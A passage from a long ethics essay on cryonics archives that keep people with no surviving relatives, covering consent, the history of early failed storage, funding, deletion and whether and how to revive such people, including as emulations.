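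It would be safer for the deciding committee to include people who have no cryonics contract and receive no pay from the archive. Each record could also have an advocate whose only job is to argue for that person's wishes and interests. Goodin notes that a court system with opposing lawyers works only if each person has someone arguing for them. One advocate could represent many stored people, but an advocate with 9,600 clients would represent most of them in name only, and one who represented two people competing for the same place would have a conflict of interest.

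### Whose decision it was

Custodians need to know whether the stored person chose storage. Sparks Brain Preservation has one set of forms for people who enrol themselves and another for people enrolling a relative. A century later the two kinds of record could look identical, so the archive should record in its index who signed the form. A form signed by the next of kin shows what the relative wanted. The relative may have known the dead person's mind or may just have been unable to let go, and once the relative dies nobody can ask. Some stored people never had a considered view, such as the six-year-old boy in Perry's history who died of leukaemia.

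Relatives can also prevent storage that someone wanted. As a teenager, Beverly Greenberg, who used the name Gillian Cummings, had her father's newly buried body dug up so that he could be stored. She became vice president of the Cryonics Society of New York and, according to Perry, clearly wanted preservation for herself, but she hadn't made the arrangements when she died in 1973. None of her living relatives was interested in cryonics, and they had her cremated.

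In 1990 Alcor froze a woman whose will, it later emerged, said she didn't want to be frozen. Perry reports that her husband, a cryonicist, fought the case through the California courts, arguing that she had revoked the will, which survived only as a photocopy. He lost, and she was buried in 1994 under a court order. Perry, also a cryonicist, counts this among the failures of storage, but if the will still expressed her wishes, the failure was freezing her. He advises anyone who wants a dying person preserved to get that person's informed consent in a clear document.

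The husband could have made a fairly strong argument that burying his wife by mistake would be worse than storing her by mistake. If she had changed her mind, burial destroyed her only chance of revival, while if she hadn't, a few more years of storage would have caused her no suffering. But the same argument would defeat every written refusal, because storage always keeps more options open than burial. It can better justify a delay while somebody checks the evidence of the person's wishes. Once that evidence is reasonably clear, the refusal should count, even though acting on it is irreversible.

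In that case, somebody found the will. A person without survivors may have left a similar one in a solicitor's basement, with no heir to look for it. The archive therefore has to have probate records searched, preferably before it accepts the body. Its staff may not be eager to find a reason to turn a client away, so an outsider should do this search too.

### How far old wishes bind

When a custodian judges whether Ruth's advance directive still reflects her wishes, the time between her signing it and entering storage should matter much more than the directive's total age. Doctors have reason to be wary of an old directive because the patient may have changed their mind since signing it, but Ruth has had no opportunity to change hers since she went into storage. If she confirmed her wishes a month before she died, eighty years in liquid nitrogen haven't made them out of date. If she signed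 at thirty and never looked at the form again before dying at eighty-five, it was already weak evidence when she entered storage.

The world around her does change, and some wishes depend on facts. Suppose Ruth wrote "no emulation" because she had read that a computer could never feel anything. If people later had good evidence that emulations were conscious, her reason would no longer hold, and a surrogate who knew that reason might set the instruction aside. But she may have written the same words because she believed an emulation would be somebody else, an objection that no discovery about consciousness would answer. If the custodian can't tell which reason she had, it should follow the refusal as written, since otherwise it would be choosing her reasons for her.

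Requests bind less strictly than refusals. Honoring a refusal usually only requires leaving someone alone, while honoring a request to be kept at any cost takes resources that the living may need to care for other people. A request for storage also leaves some later questions open, such as whether the person consented to being woken by a method they had never heard of. Archives could make many of these decisions easier by asking new clients to write down their reasons as well as their choices, and to say whom they would trust to interpret them if everyone they knew was dead.

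## Keeping a stored record or deleting it

A frozen brain stays frozen only while somebody keeps buying liquid nitrogen, so Ruth's could thaw even if she left clear instructions. Most of the first people in cryonic storage were lost because somebody stopped buying it.

### Seventeen early freezings

Perry counts seventeen documented freezings up to the end of 1973, and all but one failed. Five or six later ones also ended, or continued in doubtful conditions such as burial in permafrost. Money was a factor in most of these cases. The organisations expected relatives to pay the running costs, and Song and Dever write that grieving families generally paid for a year or two and then stopped.

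Some relatives stopped paying much sooner. Andrew Mihok's relatives refused to pay after he had spent two weeks on dry ice. Paul Hurst's son lost interest in the payments when he moved to Australia. Clara Dostal's two children kept her on dry ice for nearly two years and then buried her, unhappy with both the cost and the emotional burden. Money was not always the whole reason. In 1983, Samuel Berkowitz's relatives were losing the will or the means to continue. They apparently had an offer to keep his head in storage for free, but they turned it down and buried him in formaldehyde.

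Perry wrote this from inside the movement. He was Alcor's patient care director and "a future patient himself", as Hayden (2019) put it in *In Cryonics Lawsuit, Son Fights for Father's Frozen Head*. The Cryonics Society's obituary calls him the movement's unofficial chronicler. His history opens by noting that the failures mainly had nothing to do with Alcor, and the comparison with a generation of amateurs does make Alcor look better. But he had little reason to invent facts so embarrassing to cryonics in general, and he admits that some dates may be wrong by a year or two. His view that uncommitted relatives were to blame deserves more caution, since the worst losses happened in the care of a cryonics society's own president.

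### Chatsworth

Robert Nelson ran the Cryonics Society of California. By March 1969 he had three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary, and the mortician, Joseph Klockgether, wanted them gone. The two men had someone cut open a capsule that already held a fourth body, fitted all four people inside, and waited while a welder resealed it. In May 1970 Nelson lowered the capsule into an underground vault he had bought at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles.

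Nelson later said in a court document that the relatives had stopped sending money and that he had maintained the capsule for another year and a half. Perry infers that he quietly let the four thaw by about the end of 1971. A second capsule, which held three people, including an eight-year-old girl, failed around the middle of 1974 and went without liquid nitrogen for a long time before anyone noticed. Nelson testified that he refilled it and kept it going for several more years, though by then there was probably nothing left to save. The third capsule still worked when he gave up in April 1979. It held a man whom Nelson had frozen ten months after death and the six-year-old boy who had died of leukaemia, whose father had been dealing with the nitrogen supplier himself. Nine people thawed across the three capsules.

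Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle*, a source outside the movement, gives a similar account with "eight or so" bodies, and reports that the relatives of three of the dead had paid $31,294. Several families sued. The court found Nelson liable for fraud, and both Nelson and Klockgether liable for intentionally causing emotional distress. The awards totaled about $928,000, according to the magazine *Cryonics*. Klockgether's insurance paid $400,000, and Nelson paid none of his share.

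The law did respond, but to the families' distress. If the nine had left no survivors, it is hard to see who would have sued, or for what.

Devotion wasn't enough to prevent failure either. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, looked after his wife Ann in a similar vault in New Jersey from 1971. Her capsule had no instruments to show its temperature or nitrogen level, and he checked it only every seven weeks, when the nitrogen had nearly run out. In 1978 somebody caused a leak by breaking ice off the lid with a hammer or similar tool. After two more breakdowns, during which Ann's body and that of a woman stored with her partly decomposed, DeBlasio buried them both. Mike Darwin, who helped to remove the bodies, said the women had lost their chances through lack of sense rather than lack of money.

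### James Bedford's family

The one success among the seventeen also depended on relatives. *Dear Dr. Bedford* (Darwin 1991) tells the story in an open letter for Bedford to read if he ever wakes. Nelson's society froze Bedford in January 1967. Six days later his wife Ruby and his son Norman took him away and sent him to a company in Phoenix, a move that Darwin thinks saved him from Chatsworth. When the container there began to leak, he was moved to a Californian firm that made cryogenic equipment. That firm gave him up in 1976, after its liability insurer found out about him. Norman then drove him on a rented trailer to a cryonics company near San Francisco, and fetched him back a year later because the bills kept rising.

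Quartz reports that the family seems to have kept Bedford in a self-storage unit from 1977 to 1982 and topped up the nitrogen themselves. Their supplier had worked out what was in the tank and charged an extra $60 per delivery. Other relatives challenged the arrangement in court, and defending and maintaining it cost nearly two and a half times the $100,000 Bedford had left for research.

Relatives were therefore the weak point in most of the early cases, but Bedford would have thawed without his. According to Darwin, neither Ruby nor Norman really believed cryonics would work. They kept him frozen because he had asked them to. A custodian can't count on finding relatives like these, since only one family in seventeen managed to do this, and even they couldn't have continued forever. In 1987, on Ruby's instructions, Norman gave Alcor permanent custody. Bedford's money had run out long before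 then. Jerry Leaf, an Alcor director who had never known Bedford, paid most of the cost himself and took out extra insurance on his own life to cover future costs.

### Paying in advance

The second generation of cryonics organisations required full payment for storage upfront. They borrowed the model cemeteries use to maintain graves, in which interest on a lump sum pays for upkeep. The money often comes from the stored person's life insurance. The minimum goal in the agreement behind Alcor's Patient Care Trust is for principal and income together to keep the patients in storage for as long as necessary.

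The lump sum depends on the annual cost of storage and how much of the fund can safely be spent each year. Merkle (2012) worked out both in *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor*, when he was on Alcor's board. In 2011 Alcor spent about $170,000 on storing 36 whole bodies and 71 heads. Ten heads take up as much space as one body, and costs rise roughly in line with the number of containers, so he divided the bill by volume and got about $3,944 a year for a body and $394 for a head. He wanted the trust to spend only 2% of its value each year, so the fund must be fifty times the annual bill, or about $197,200 for a body and $19,720 for a head.

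Merkle considers it unsafe for an archive to spend 4% of its savings a year, as retired people often do. He assumes that investments earn an average of 7% a year above inflation, but a few bad years could shrink the fund until the same bills took 7% or 8% of it annually, and it might then never recover. A pensioner can accept a small risk of running out of money after thirty or forty years, but stored people may need funding for centuries. If the archive spends 2% a year, most of the return stays invested, and Merkle expects the fund eventually to pay for revival too. His 7% figure is based on American shares between 1950 and 2009, though, and returns over the next few centuries may be lower.

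In a simpler, hypothetical case, a record costs $100 a year to store and its fund earns 2% a year after inflation. A $5,000 fund would then pay for storage indefinitely from its earnings. The 9,600 people in the archive without survivors would need $48 million in total. Unlike Merkle's plan, this one has no margin, and if storage costs rose 1% a year faster than other prices, each record would need about $10,000.

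Alcor's own trust has come close to financial trouble. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* reports that the trust was spending 5% of its value a year by 2010 because some patients had arrived with too little money. The rate fell to 2.5% only because an unexpected bequest doubled the trust. Prices may still be too low. Merkle calculated that Alcor should charge $290,000 for a whole body, including the initial procedure, but in 2026 it charged roughly $220,000, according to Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026). Unless storage has become much cheaper, someone other than the patient is paying part of the cost.

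Prepayment suits persons without survivors because their storage then doesn't depend on anyone caring about them. Merkle notes that lawsuits against stored patients often come from relatives who want the money, so persons without families may even be safer than those with them. But the archive needs an outside auditor, because no relative is checking how it spends the money. People who could never afford to prepay still need somebody else to provide the $5,000.

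### How long a custodian lasts

A full fund is little use if the organisation managing it disappears. Max More, who had just stepped down as Alcor's chief executive, discussed this objection in the magazine *Cryonics* (2020). None of the three organisations that handled freezings in the 1960s outlasted the 1970s. He cites a study of over 25,000 listed North American companies, about half of which disappeared every decade, whatever their age. At that rate, one in a thousand would survive a century. But many of those companies merged with others, and More points out that the stored people only need somebody to look after them, whatever the organisation is called.

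Some institutions last much longer. Of the 85 that More lists as over 500 years old, 70 are universities. Old family firms in Japan have often survived because the head legally adopted a capable adult as heir. These examples are all survivors, so they don't show how many similar institutions failed, but they do suggest that a custodian should choose its successors deliberately rather than wait for enthusiasts to turn up.

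Small differences in annual risk add up over a century. The following figures are illustrative:

| Arrangement | Records left after 100 years |
|---|---|
| One custodian with a 1% chance of failing each year | 37% |
| One custodian with a 0.1% chance of failing each year | 90% |
| Two independent custodians, each with a 1% chance, neither replaced if it fails | 60% |
| The same two, if the survivor finds a new partner within the year | 99% |

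Each custodian can hold a copy of a scan or a paused emulation, but a brain can be in only one place. The second custodian of a brain must therefore be an organisation that has agreed to collect it in time and has the money to do so. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions* lets members list "endangerment contacts", who may pay for storage, help to move the body or take it over. Anyone who expects to outlast their friends should list organisations as well as people.

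The last two rows also assume that the custodians fail independently. One new law can close two archives in the same country, and one software fault can make two copies of a file unreadable.

A custodian can also fail while it still has money. The Daily Beast reports that in 2021 Valeria Udalova, a co-founder of the Russian company KrioRus, had workers cut through a warehouse wall, drain the liquid nitrogen from the containers and load dozens of bodies onto a truck. Police stopped her. According to The Wire Science, she and her former husband and co-founder, Danila Medvedev, were fighting over 81 bodies, and she claimed that she was renting the building. She later moved three large containers to an unfinished building some 170 km from Moscow. In a comment quoted in *Kriorus update*, Medvedev said one good thing about this was that it showed people were ready to fight for stored patients.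 But people also fight over property such as paintings and land, and if the founders had cared mainly about the patients, neither would have wanted anyone to drain the nitrogen.

### Killing, ceasing to aid and disposing of property

Suppose Ruth's archive runs short of money and its custodian considers ending her storage. If the record is only her remains, or a description of a possible new person, the custodian would be disposing of an object. The custodian should still respect her wishes and privacy, but once the money for her storage has run out, cost is usually a good enough reason to stop. If she is dormant, the custodian would be either killing her or ceasing to keep her alive, and most people think killing is worse. For example, someone who kills a stranger to save $5,000 is a murderer, but someone who keeps $5,000 instead of sending it to a famine charity is not, even if perhaps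 he should have sent it.

Whether a custodian who ends a record's preservation is killing or withdrawing aid depends partly on the kind of record. A brain in liquid nitrogen thaws unless someone keeps refilling the container, so a custodian who stops refilling it is withdrawing aid. The only copy of a file may stay readable for years if left alone, so wiping the disk is closer to killing. Letting the last machine that can read the file break down is closer to withdrawing aid.

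It also depends on who has been providing the help. Philosophers often compare a doctor who switches off a dying patient's ventilator with an intruder who does the same. Most people would say that the doctor has stopped treatment and the intruder has killed the patient. Similarly, a custodian that has been buying Ruth's nitrogen out of its own budget might say it is just ending its charity, whereas a rival who drained her container would be killing her.

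That defence is much weaker if Ruth paid in advance. Her money was meant to pay for the nitrogen, and a custodian that thawed her and kept the fund would be taking her only means of survival for profit. Even a custodian that was never paid may have made things worse for her by accepting her, because another archive might have taken her at the time. It would then be like someone who swims out to a drowning child while the other bathers stay on the beach, and who can't just change their mind halfway.

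Cost can therefore hardly ever justify killing someone who wants to live, but it can justify ceasing to aid them if the burden is heavy or other people need the help more, provided the custodian hasn't promised the help or taken payment for it. Consequentialists would say that these distinctions matter much less than how likely Ruth is to be recoverable and what else the money could do. A custodian with no promise to keep has to answer those two questions whether or not the consequentialists are right.

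### The price of a small chance

If, again for illustration, a record has a 5% chance of holding a recoverable person and permanent storage costs $5,000, the custodian pays an average of $100,000 for each recoverable person stored. If there is a 10% chance that anyone ever develops revival, the cost per expected revival is $1 million. If the archive also has a 37% chance of surviving until then, the cost is about $2.7 million.

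The result is very sensitive to the first guess. An excellent record with a 13% chance would lower the initial price to about $38,000, while a badly damaged one with a 0.1% chance would raise it to $5 million. The price also depends on the method of storage, but not on whether anyone remembers the person. With Merkle's figures and a 5% chance, the initial price is about $400,000 for a head and $4 million for a whole body.

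Storage looks reasonable at $100,000, compared with what hospitals can spend on one very ill patient, but hard to defend at several million if the money would otherwise save people who are certainly alive. In storage's favour, the fund spends only its return, so the $5,000 remains available for another use if the record is lost or the person wakes. Also, when stored people paid for themselves, that money, like the money they spent on holidays, was never available for a children's hospital. The calculation is most useful for deciding how much a public body or a charity should spend on people who left no funds.

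Some people would rather save one patient for certain than take a 5% chance of saving each of twenty, even though both options save one person on average. They aren't obviously mistaken. But a custodian with thousands of records would take this gamble so many times that the average becomes a fairly good guide, as long as the chances are independent. The chances aren't fully independent, because if revival turns out to be impossible, all the records fail together.

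### Reasons for deletion

The clearest reason to end storage is that the stored person asked for it. Ruth might have written that she wanted to be kept for no more than 150 years, because she didn't want to wake in a world where she recognised nothing. A clear refusal like this counts even if her brain is in perfect condition.

Berkowitz's family were entitled to stop paying, but if someone really did offer to store his head for free, their refusal ended his chance of revival without saving them any storage costs. If he wanted burial or hated the idea of losing his body, they were right to refuse. Otherwise, it is hard to see why their preference should have decided the matter.

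Deletion can also protect someone from theft and abuse. A thief would need a truck to steal a frozen body, but could copy a file in minutes without the archive noticing. If the technology to run the file existed, the thief could secretly wake the person again and again and make them work or suffer. Many people would think this worse than never waking.

Deleting a record makes its loss certain in order to prevent abuse that may never happen. A hospital in the path of an invading army tries to evacuate its patients rather than kill them to spare them possible cruelty. Similarly, an archive can take the file off its network, encrypt it and divide the key between two custodians. The file then remains usable only if both custodians survive. If each has a 1% chance of failing every year, only about 13% of such files will still be usable after a century. Deletion seems defensible only if such protections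 have failed or are about to fail, abuse is likely, and the person left no sign of preferring to take the risk. It must also happen before the file is stolen, because deleting the original doesn't remove a thief's copy.

The third reason is damage beyond recovery. Song and Dever insist that a brain whose fine structure was lost before preservation can't be revived even in theory. Song once examined the best-preserved tissue from a human brain that was placed in fixative after a long delay. It looked fine under an ordinary microscope, but an electron microscope showed ruined synapses and a structure full of holes. She later cancelled her own contract with Alcor. If a record is in this state throughout, nobody is dormant in it and nobody could make a faithful successor from it. The custodian should treat it as remains and end storage decently, unless the person wanted it to continue and there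 is money to pay for it.

But damage is easy to misjudge in both directions. When Alcor opened Bedford's container in 1991, his nose had collapsed and his chest had cracked, but water ice from 1967 still lay unmelted on his body, so he had never thawed. The six-year-old boy at Chatsworth had cracks that some people took as evidence of thawing and refreezing. Perry attributes them to how fast Nelson first cooled him, and describes the body as generally well preserved when his family buried it. Other brains have kept visible synapses after delays of many hours, so a long delay alone doesn't prove a record is worthless.

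### Checks before an irreversible step

Keeping a record for another year is a mistake the custodian can correct, but thawing or deleting it is not. Before doing either, the custodian should make these checks:

1. Who is in the container? Four people shared one welded capsule at Chatsworth, and ending one person's storage could have thawed the other three.
2. What did the person want? The outside search for later instructions has to be finished first.
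3. Is the record really beyond recovery? Someone who gains nothing from the answer should examine it. A CT scan, which Alcor now does for almost every patient, doesn't require thawing, but it can't show synapses. A small tissue sample can, although it may not represent the whole brain.
4. Would cheaper storage do? According to Perry, cryonicists saved several patients whose money had run out by keeping only their heads. The custodian needs to know whether the person would have accepted this. Hayden reports that a son sued Alcor for, he alleged, wrongfully removing his father's head.
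5. Will anyone else take the record? The custodian should ask the person's listed contacts and other archives, and publish a notice for people it doesn't know about. For a person without survivors, a year is probably too short.
6. Who gains if storage ends? Nobody who would receive the fund, the space or the tissue should have a vote.
7. Can the custodian begin with a step that it can reverse? It can lock a file away for ten years before erasing it. One of Alcor's large containers normally stays cold for about three months without a refill, so even after the last scheduled delivery, a late objection could still save the person inside.

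## Whether to revive someone whom no one living knows

Suppose a laboratory announces a method that might wake Ruth. Her brain is in good condition, her fund still has money, and nobody alive has ever met her. Until now, the safe choice for her custodian was to leave her in storage. That is less obviously safe once revival is possible, because if nobody ever wakes her, she has spent eighty years in storage for nothing. But a failed revival could leave somebody suffering, and the custodian couldn't undo it without ending that person's life.

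Francesca Minerva's encyclopedia entry *Cryonics* (2021) suggests that future people may have no interest in reviving those with whom they have no meaningful connection. Gabriel Rothblatt makes a similar point in *Don't Go To Sleep In The Cold!* (2012), recalling Benjamin Franklin's observation that the sun revived flies that had drowned in his wine and remarking that nobody wants to revive every such fly. These are guesses about what people will want to do, and they don't settle what people would owe the stored person.

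### Arguments for a duty to revive

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do so, whether the person in danger is a neighbour or a distant stranger. If Ruth is dormant, she will lose the rest of her life unless somebody acts, so this principle applies to her even though no one living knows her. Tena Thau's *Cryonics for all?* (2020) uses a general principle of beneficence to argue that governments should promote cryonics, which could mean paying for it, encouraging it or even requiring it. People benefit from storage only if they are revived, so a government that accepted Thau's argument would have at least as much reason to revive people as to freeze them, whether or not anyone knows them.

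A promise binds only those who made it or took it over. Merkle (2018) writes in *Revival of Alcor Patients* that the third part of Alcor's mission is to restore all its patients to health and to society, and admits that the organisation had historically ignored this part. A mission statement isn't a guarantee, but clients pay partly because they believe it. An archive that later takes over their containers and funds should take over the commitment as well. The rest of society made no such promise, so it only has to respect Ruth's contract as it would any other.

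Fairness extends the duty a little further. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe it to the other members to do their part. If later clients wake thanks to research that Ruth's generation paid for, and then vote to leave that generation frozen, they would be taking the benefit without doing their part. If a government ran or licensed the archive, people who trusted it have a similar claim on that government, even if they paid nothing. But fairness doesn't clearly bind someone who merely lives in a society with better medicine. Robert Nozick objected to Hart's principle in 1974, arguing that people can't put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for.

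Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, went much further. He thought that the living owe resurrection to everyone who has ever died, and called this the common task of humanity. Parents use up their lives raising children, and each generation lives on what earlier ones built. Fyodorov considered it shameful to enjoy this inheritance and leave the dead in their graves. He wanted people to stop using science for war and use it to gather the scattered matter of their ancestors and restore them. He was an Orthodox Christian and believed that this work would carry out God's will. Perry's *Some Thoughts on "Coming Back"* presents him as a forerunner who can motivate cryonicists today.

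If children owe this debt to their parents, nobody owes it to Ruth, who left no children. Fyodorov would answer that all people are kin and that the living owe it jointly to all the dead. Unlike the rescue argument, his would then cover Ruth even if she is dead rather than dormant. But the debt is hard to accept as a strict duty. Children never agreed to repay their parents in kind, and gratitude doesn't usually require it. Almost all of the hundred billion or so people who have died left nothing that anyone could use to restore them. Some of the dead would also have hated the idea, and reviving them against their wishes would be a poor way to repay them.

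Of these arguments, only the one from rescue gives strangers who made no promise and joined no scheme a fairly convincing reason to revive Ruth. It holds only if the person who wakes is Ruth, her life is then worth living, and the burden of reviving her is bearable.

### Cost, damage and the chance of a new person

David Shaw's *Cryoethics* (2009) lists the expense of revival to a future society among the objections to cryonics. Nobody can price revival yet. Merkle estimates that analysing an atom-by-atom scan of one brain would take about a million billion joules of electricity, and thinks the analysis might cost as little as $10,000. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $28 million. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that electricity will become far cheaper.

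If reviving someone costs $28 million, a health service could almost certainly do more good by treating people who are already awake, but if it costs $10,000, refusing would be difficult to defend. Whether anyone living knows the person doesn't change either judgement, unless the health service counts a family's joy as part of the benefit. A hospital that counted it would treat a widower's heart attack as less urgent because fewer people would miss him.

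Revival could also go wrong. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the researcher Anders Sandberg warns that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. One possible cause, according to *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025), is that software that traces nerve cells through a scan can miss some of the synapses, which could erase or distort memories. The paper adds that cheap emulations might have mental disorders that don't occur in nature. Merkle accepts that archives may eventually have to revive people imperfectly, and describes the result as a healthy patient with some amnesia. Amnesia is worse for someone without survivors, like Ruth, because nobody could tell her what she had forgotten.

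If revival would create a new person, the rescue argument fails, because there would be no one to rescue and nobody owes a happy life to a person who doesn't exist yet. This objection is much stronger against running a scan than against repairing Ruth's own brain, so it is mainly a reason to wait for repair if she can be stored that long.

### Waking with everyone gone

Shaw also lists the objection that no friends or family will be left when the person wakes. Perry, who is optimistic about revival, takes this objection seriously in a short story about James Bedford. Bedford wakes in a virtual world, finds that his wife and everyone else he knew are gone, and feels "like a fish in a desert". Simulated versions of some of them help somewhat, but they can do more harm than good once he faces the fact that they aren't the people he misses. He later becomes a counsellor to others who wake.

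The loneliness argument applies least to people who were already alone when they entered storage. Ruth had outlived her family, so waking wouldn't take anyone from her. A man of thirty who said goodbye to his wife before an operation and wakes to learn that she died a century ago would lose much more.

We also don't accept this argument in ordinary rescues. If divers find a woman alive in a sunken ferry and know that her husband and children have drowned, they bring her up. Sonali Deraniyagala, an economist, lost her husband, both her sons and her parents in the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. In her memoir *Wave* (2013), she writes that she intended to kill herself, and that relatives and friends watched over her until, after several years, she could live with her memories. Her case supports rescue, but the people who kept her alive had known her before the tsunami, and Ruth would have no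 one who had known her before.

A closer case is the man anthropologists called Ishi, the last of the Yahi of California. Settlers had killed most of the Yahi, and he had been living alone before he came out of the hills in 1911. He spent his last years in a museum in San Francisco, where he showed visitors how he made tools. He made friends among the staff and, by their account, turned down an offer to move to a reservation. After he died of tuberculosis in 1916, doctors carried out an autopsy that one of his friends had tried to prevent and removed his brain, which the Smithsonian Institution kept until 2000. His life among strangers seems to have been worth living, although we know about it mostly from people who were studying him. His case also shows how easily the hosts of a person without survivors can treat him as a specimen.

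Unlike Ishi, refugees can often find others who speak their language and remember the same places. An archive could give Ruth something similar by waking her together with several people from her own time. Richard Gibson's *The cryonic refugee* (2022) concludes that a duty to help revived people can't be based on a comparison with refugees, because refugee status depends on the kind of persecution people flee and on why they can't go back. Refugees' experiences can still teach us something about how people cope.

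Survivors who recover are more likely to write memoirs than those who don't, so these examples can't show how Ruth would fare. They do suggest that losing everyone doesn't usually make a life worse than no life. Loneliness is only a weak reason not to revive her, though it is a good reason to prepare for her waking.

### Futures with no way out

The usual argument for signing up for cryonics assumes that revival can't leave anyone worse off than death. Ettinger wrote that with bad luck the frozen would stay dead. Ole Martin Moen, in *The case for cryonics*, argues that burial and cremation make death certain, so even a small chance of revival can make storage rational. Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, reports that Shaw compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite.

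Story objects that a person could wake into a trap, which he defines as a life that has permanently stopped being worth living and that the person is unable to end. An earlier essay, Story (2022) in *Cryonics*, gives four examples. A woman wakes with incurable dementia, and machines keep her alive for centuries. Another can't adapt to a strange society that forbids suicide. Researchers use cruel methods to study a third because people from her century are rare. A company runs a fourth as an emulation and won't let her leave its virtual world because her activity is profitable. In the 2024 version of the last case, the woman's mind runs at 10,000 times normal speed, so fifty calendar years feel to her like 500,000.

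Such a trap can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose a good revival brings 1,000 happy years, and each miserable year counts as much as a happy one. A trap of 500,000 years then outweighs the good outcome if its chance is more than about one in 500. Story gives no probability and says that nobody can yet estimate it well.

Ettinger told people who feared the future that they could kill themselves or "climb back into the freezer". According to Story, Moen makes a similar point. But a trap is a situation in which the person can't do either. Story adds that miserable people who are free to end their lives may still be unwilling to, so revival could leave them worse off even without a trap.

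Story writes about people who sign up without knowing what future awaits them. But a custodian deciding whether to wake Ruth can examine the existing laws, the state of her brain and the contract with whoever owns the computers, and so can check beforehand for most of the traps Story describes. These checks can't guarantee that conditions will stay good, though, and Ruth would be easier to trap than someone with a family, because nobody outside would notice if her letters stopped.

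His other objection draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches you something you couldn't have known beforehand and changes what you care about. Having a first child is the standard example, and waking in a distant century would probably be another. Ruth's wish to wake is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that waking would be good for her, since she didn't know what it would be like and might come to want different things. Story allows that someone can rationally choose such an experience to find out what it is like. Ruth's reason for signing up therefore matters, because reviving her could satisfy her curiosity about the future but couldn't give her back her old life.

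### Consent before waking

Merkle wants archives to ask members in advance which revival methods they accept. Doctors might repair the original brain in place, or take it apart to scan it and use the data to build a new brain or run an emulation. Some people would choose whichever method came first, others would allow a destructive scan only as a last resort, and a few might prefer never to be revived. A person's wishes can also conflict, for example if she wants both to keep her own brain and to be revived as early as possible.

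Many old records will contain no such instructions. Hospitals treat unconscious strangers because they assume most people want to live. Once repair is safe and routine, an archive could reasonably revive someone who asked for storage on the same assumption. It shouldn't assume consent to emulation, because many people think an emulation would be somebody else. It also shouldn't treat silence as consent to an experiment.

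Merkle also points out that the archive needs the consent of the person who wakes, who might not be the person who signed. Nobody can obtain that consent in advance. Parents can't get a child's consent before birth either, but they usually have good reason to expect the child to have an ordinary life. An archive using an untested method doesn't have good reason to expect that for the person it revives.

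### Trial waking

Perry suggests that people who want their own brains back could first wake temporarily as emulations, get used to the new world and decide how to continue. Engineers could later add what the person had learned as an emulation to the biological brain before restarting it. Perry concedes that some people would refuse to run as an emulation even briefly, and a recorded objection to emulation should rule out a trial as well.

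Suppose the archive runs an emulation of Ruth for a week to ask whether she wants to be revived. If the emulation is Ruth, she can decide for herself, which is better than leaving the decision to a committee. If it isn't, the archive is asking a new person to decide what happens to someone else's brain, and it plans to switch her off when the week ends. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying, notes that some supporters of emulation regard every new branch as a distinct person whose termination would be a death. On that view, the archive can end the trial only if the person in it agrees, so before starting, it must be ready to run her for as long as she wants to live.

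Her answer may also be hard to interpret. One respondent to the survey said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. If the emulated Ruth is glad to be there, this may show that the copy is accurate, but not that Ruth has survived. If she refuses in the first hour, she may only be in shock. She should have time, honest information and someone to talk to who doesn't work for the archive.

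If she refuses, an archive that wants a yes could restore the program to the moment before she woke and ask again. Suppose small differences in the conversation affect her mood, so that each attempt has a 20% chance of a yes. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the program always responds identically to identical words, the staff can change the words until she agrees. They could then truthfully report that she had agreed, without mentioning the women who had refused and been erased.

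The archive should accept an emulated person's first considered answer about whether she wants to be revived, and someone outside the archive should hold a log of every time it starts her program. Asking again can be fair if she remembers her earlier refusal and something relevant has changed, but asking too often could still wear her down.

### Leaving for good

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes the option to be turned off among the legal rights digital people might have, along with a right against torture. Linssen and Koene describe an uploaded person who is suffering and asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. They compare this to euthanasia and expect operators to disagree about whether to allow it.

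Switching off an emulation ends only one run of it. If a backup survives, somebody can start it again, and a woman who thought she had left for good would wake in the place she was trying to leave. A right to leave for good would therefore oblige the custodian to erase every saved state from her life as an emulation. A person whom doctors revived biologically would need a simpler right to refuse further treatment and storage.

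It is less clear whether an emulated Ruth could also demand the destruction of the original brain. The brain is hers if she is Ruth, but if she is a new person, her right covers only her own life and not the brain of someone who may still be dormant. The custodian can allow for both possibilities by erasing everything from her run, keeping the brain, and treating her refusal as strong evidence against making another emulation from it. If she had reasons for leaving other than being an emulation, those may also count against repairing the brain.

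A companion rule would forbid anyone to reload a copy that had objected to being reloaded. It would have to cover copies saved before the objection, or a company could evade it by loading an earlier file. The woman in that file hasn't refused yet, but the company already knows that she will. The rule should allow for conditional objections. If she objected because a software fault was causing her pain, and asked the staff to wake her once they had fixed it, reloading her then would follow her wishes. If she gave no such condition, the custodian should treat her objection as final.

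A waiting period before erasure would be reasonable, since people in a crisis often change their minds and may need help. It needs a fixed end enforced by someone outside the archive, because an operator who could keep extending it would have built one of Story's traps. It should also be measured in the time she experiences, because if she ran at 10,000 times normal speed, thirty calendar days would feel like more than 800 years.

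None of this protects her from a thief who already has a copy. Encryption might eventually let emulated people control where their own programs run, but with current methods it would take an enormous amount of computation. Until this or a similar protection works, the risk of theft is a reason not to run people whose consent is doubtful.

### The first people to wake

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first person emulated be of a suitable age and have no physical brain injury or mental disorder. It also asks whether an emulation would be bound by a contract that only the original person signed, and whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working on the project. If the emulation is a new person, she never signed the contract. Even if she is the person who signed, the researchers could at most stop paying her, since a broken employment contract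 doesn't justify killing anyone.

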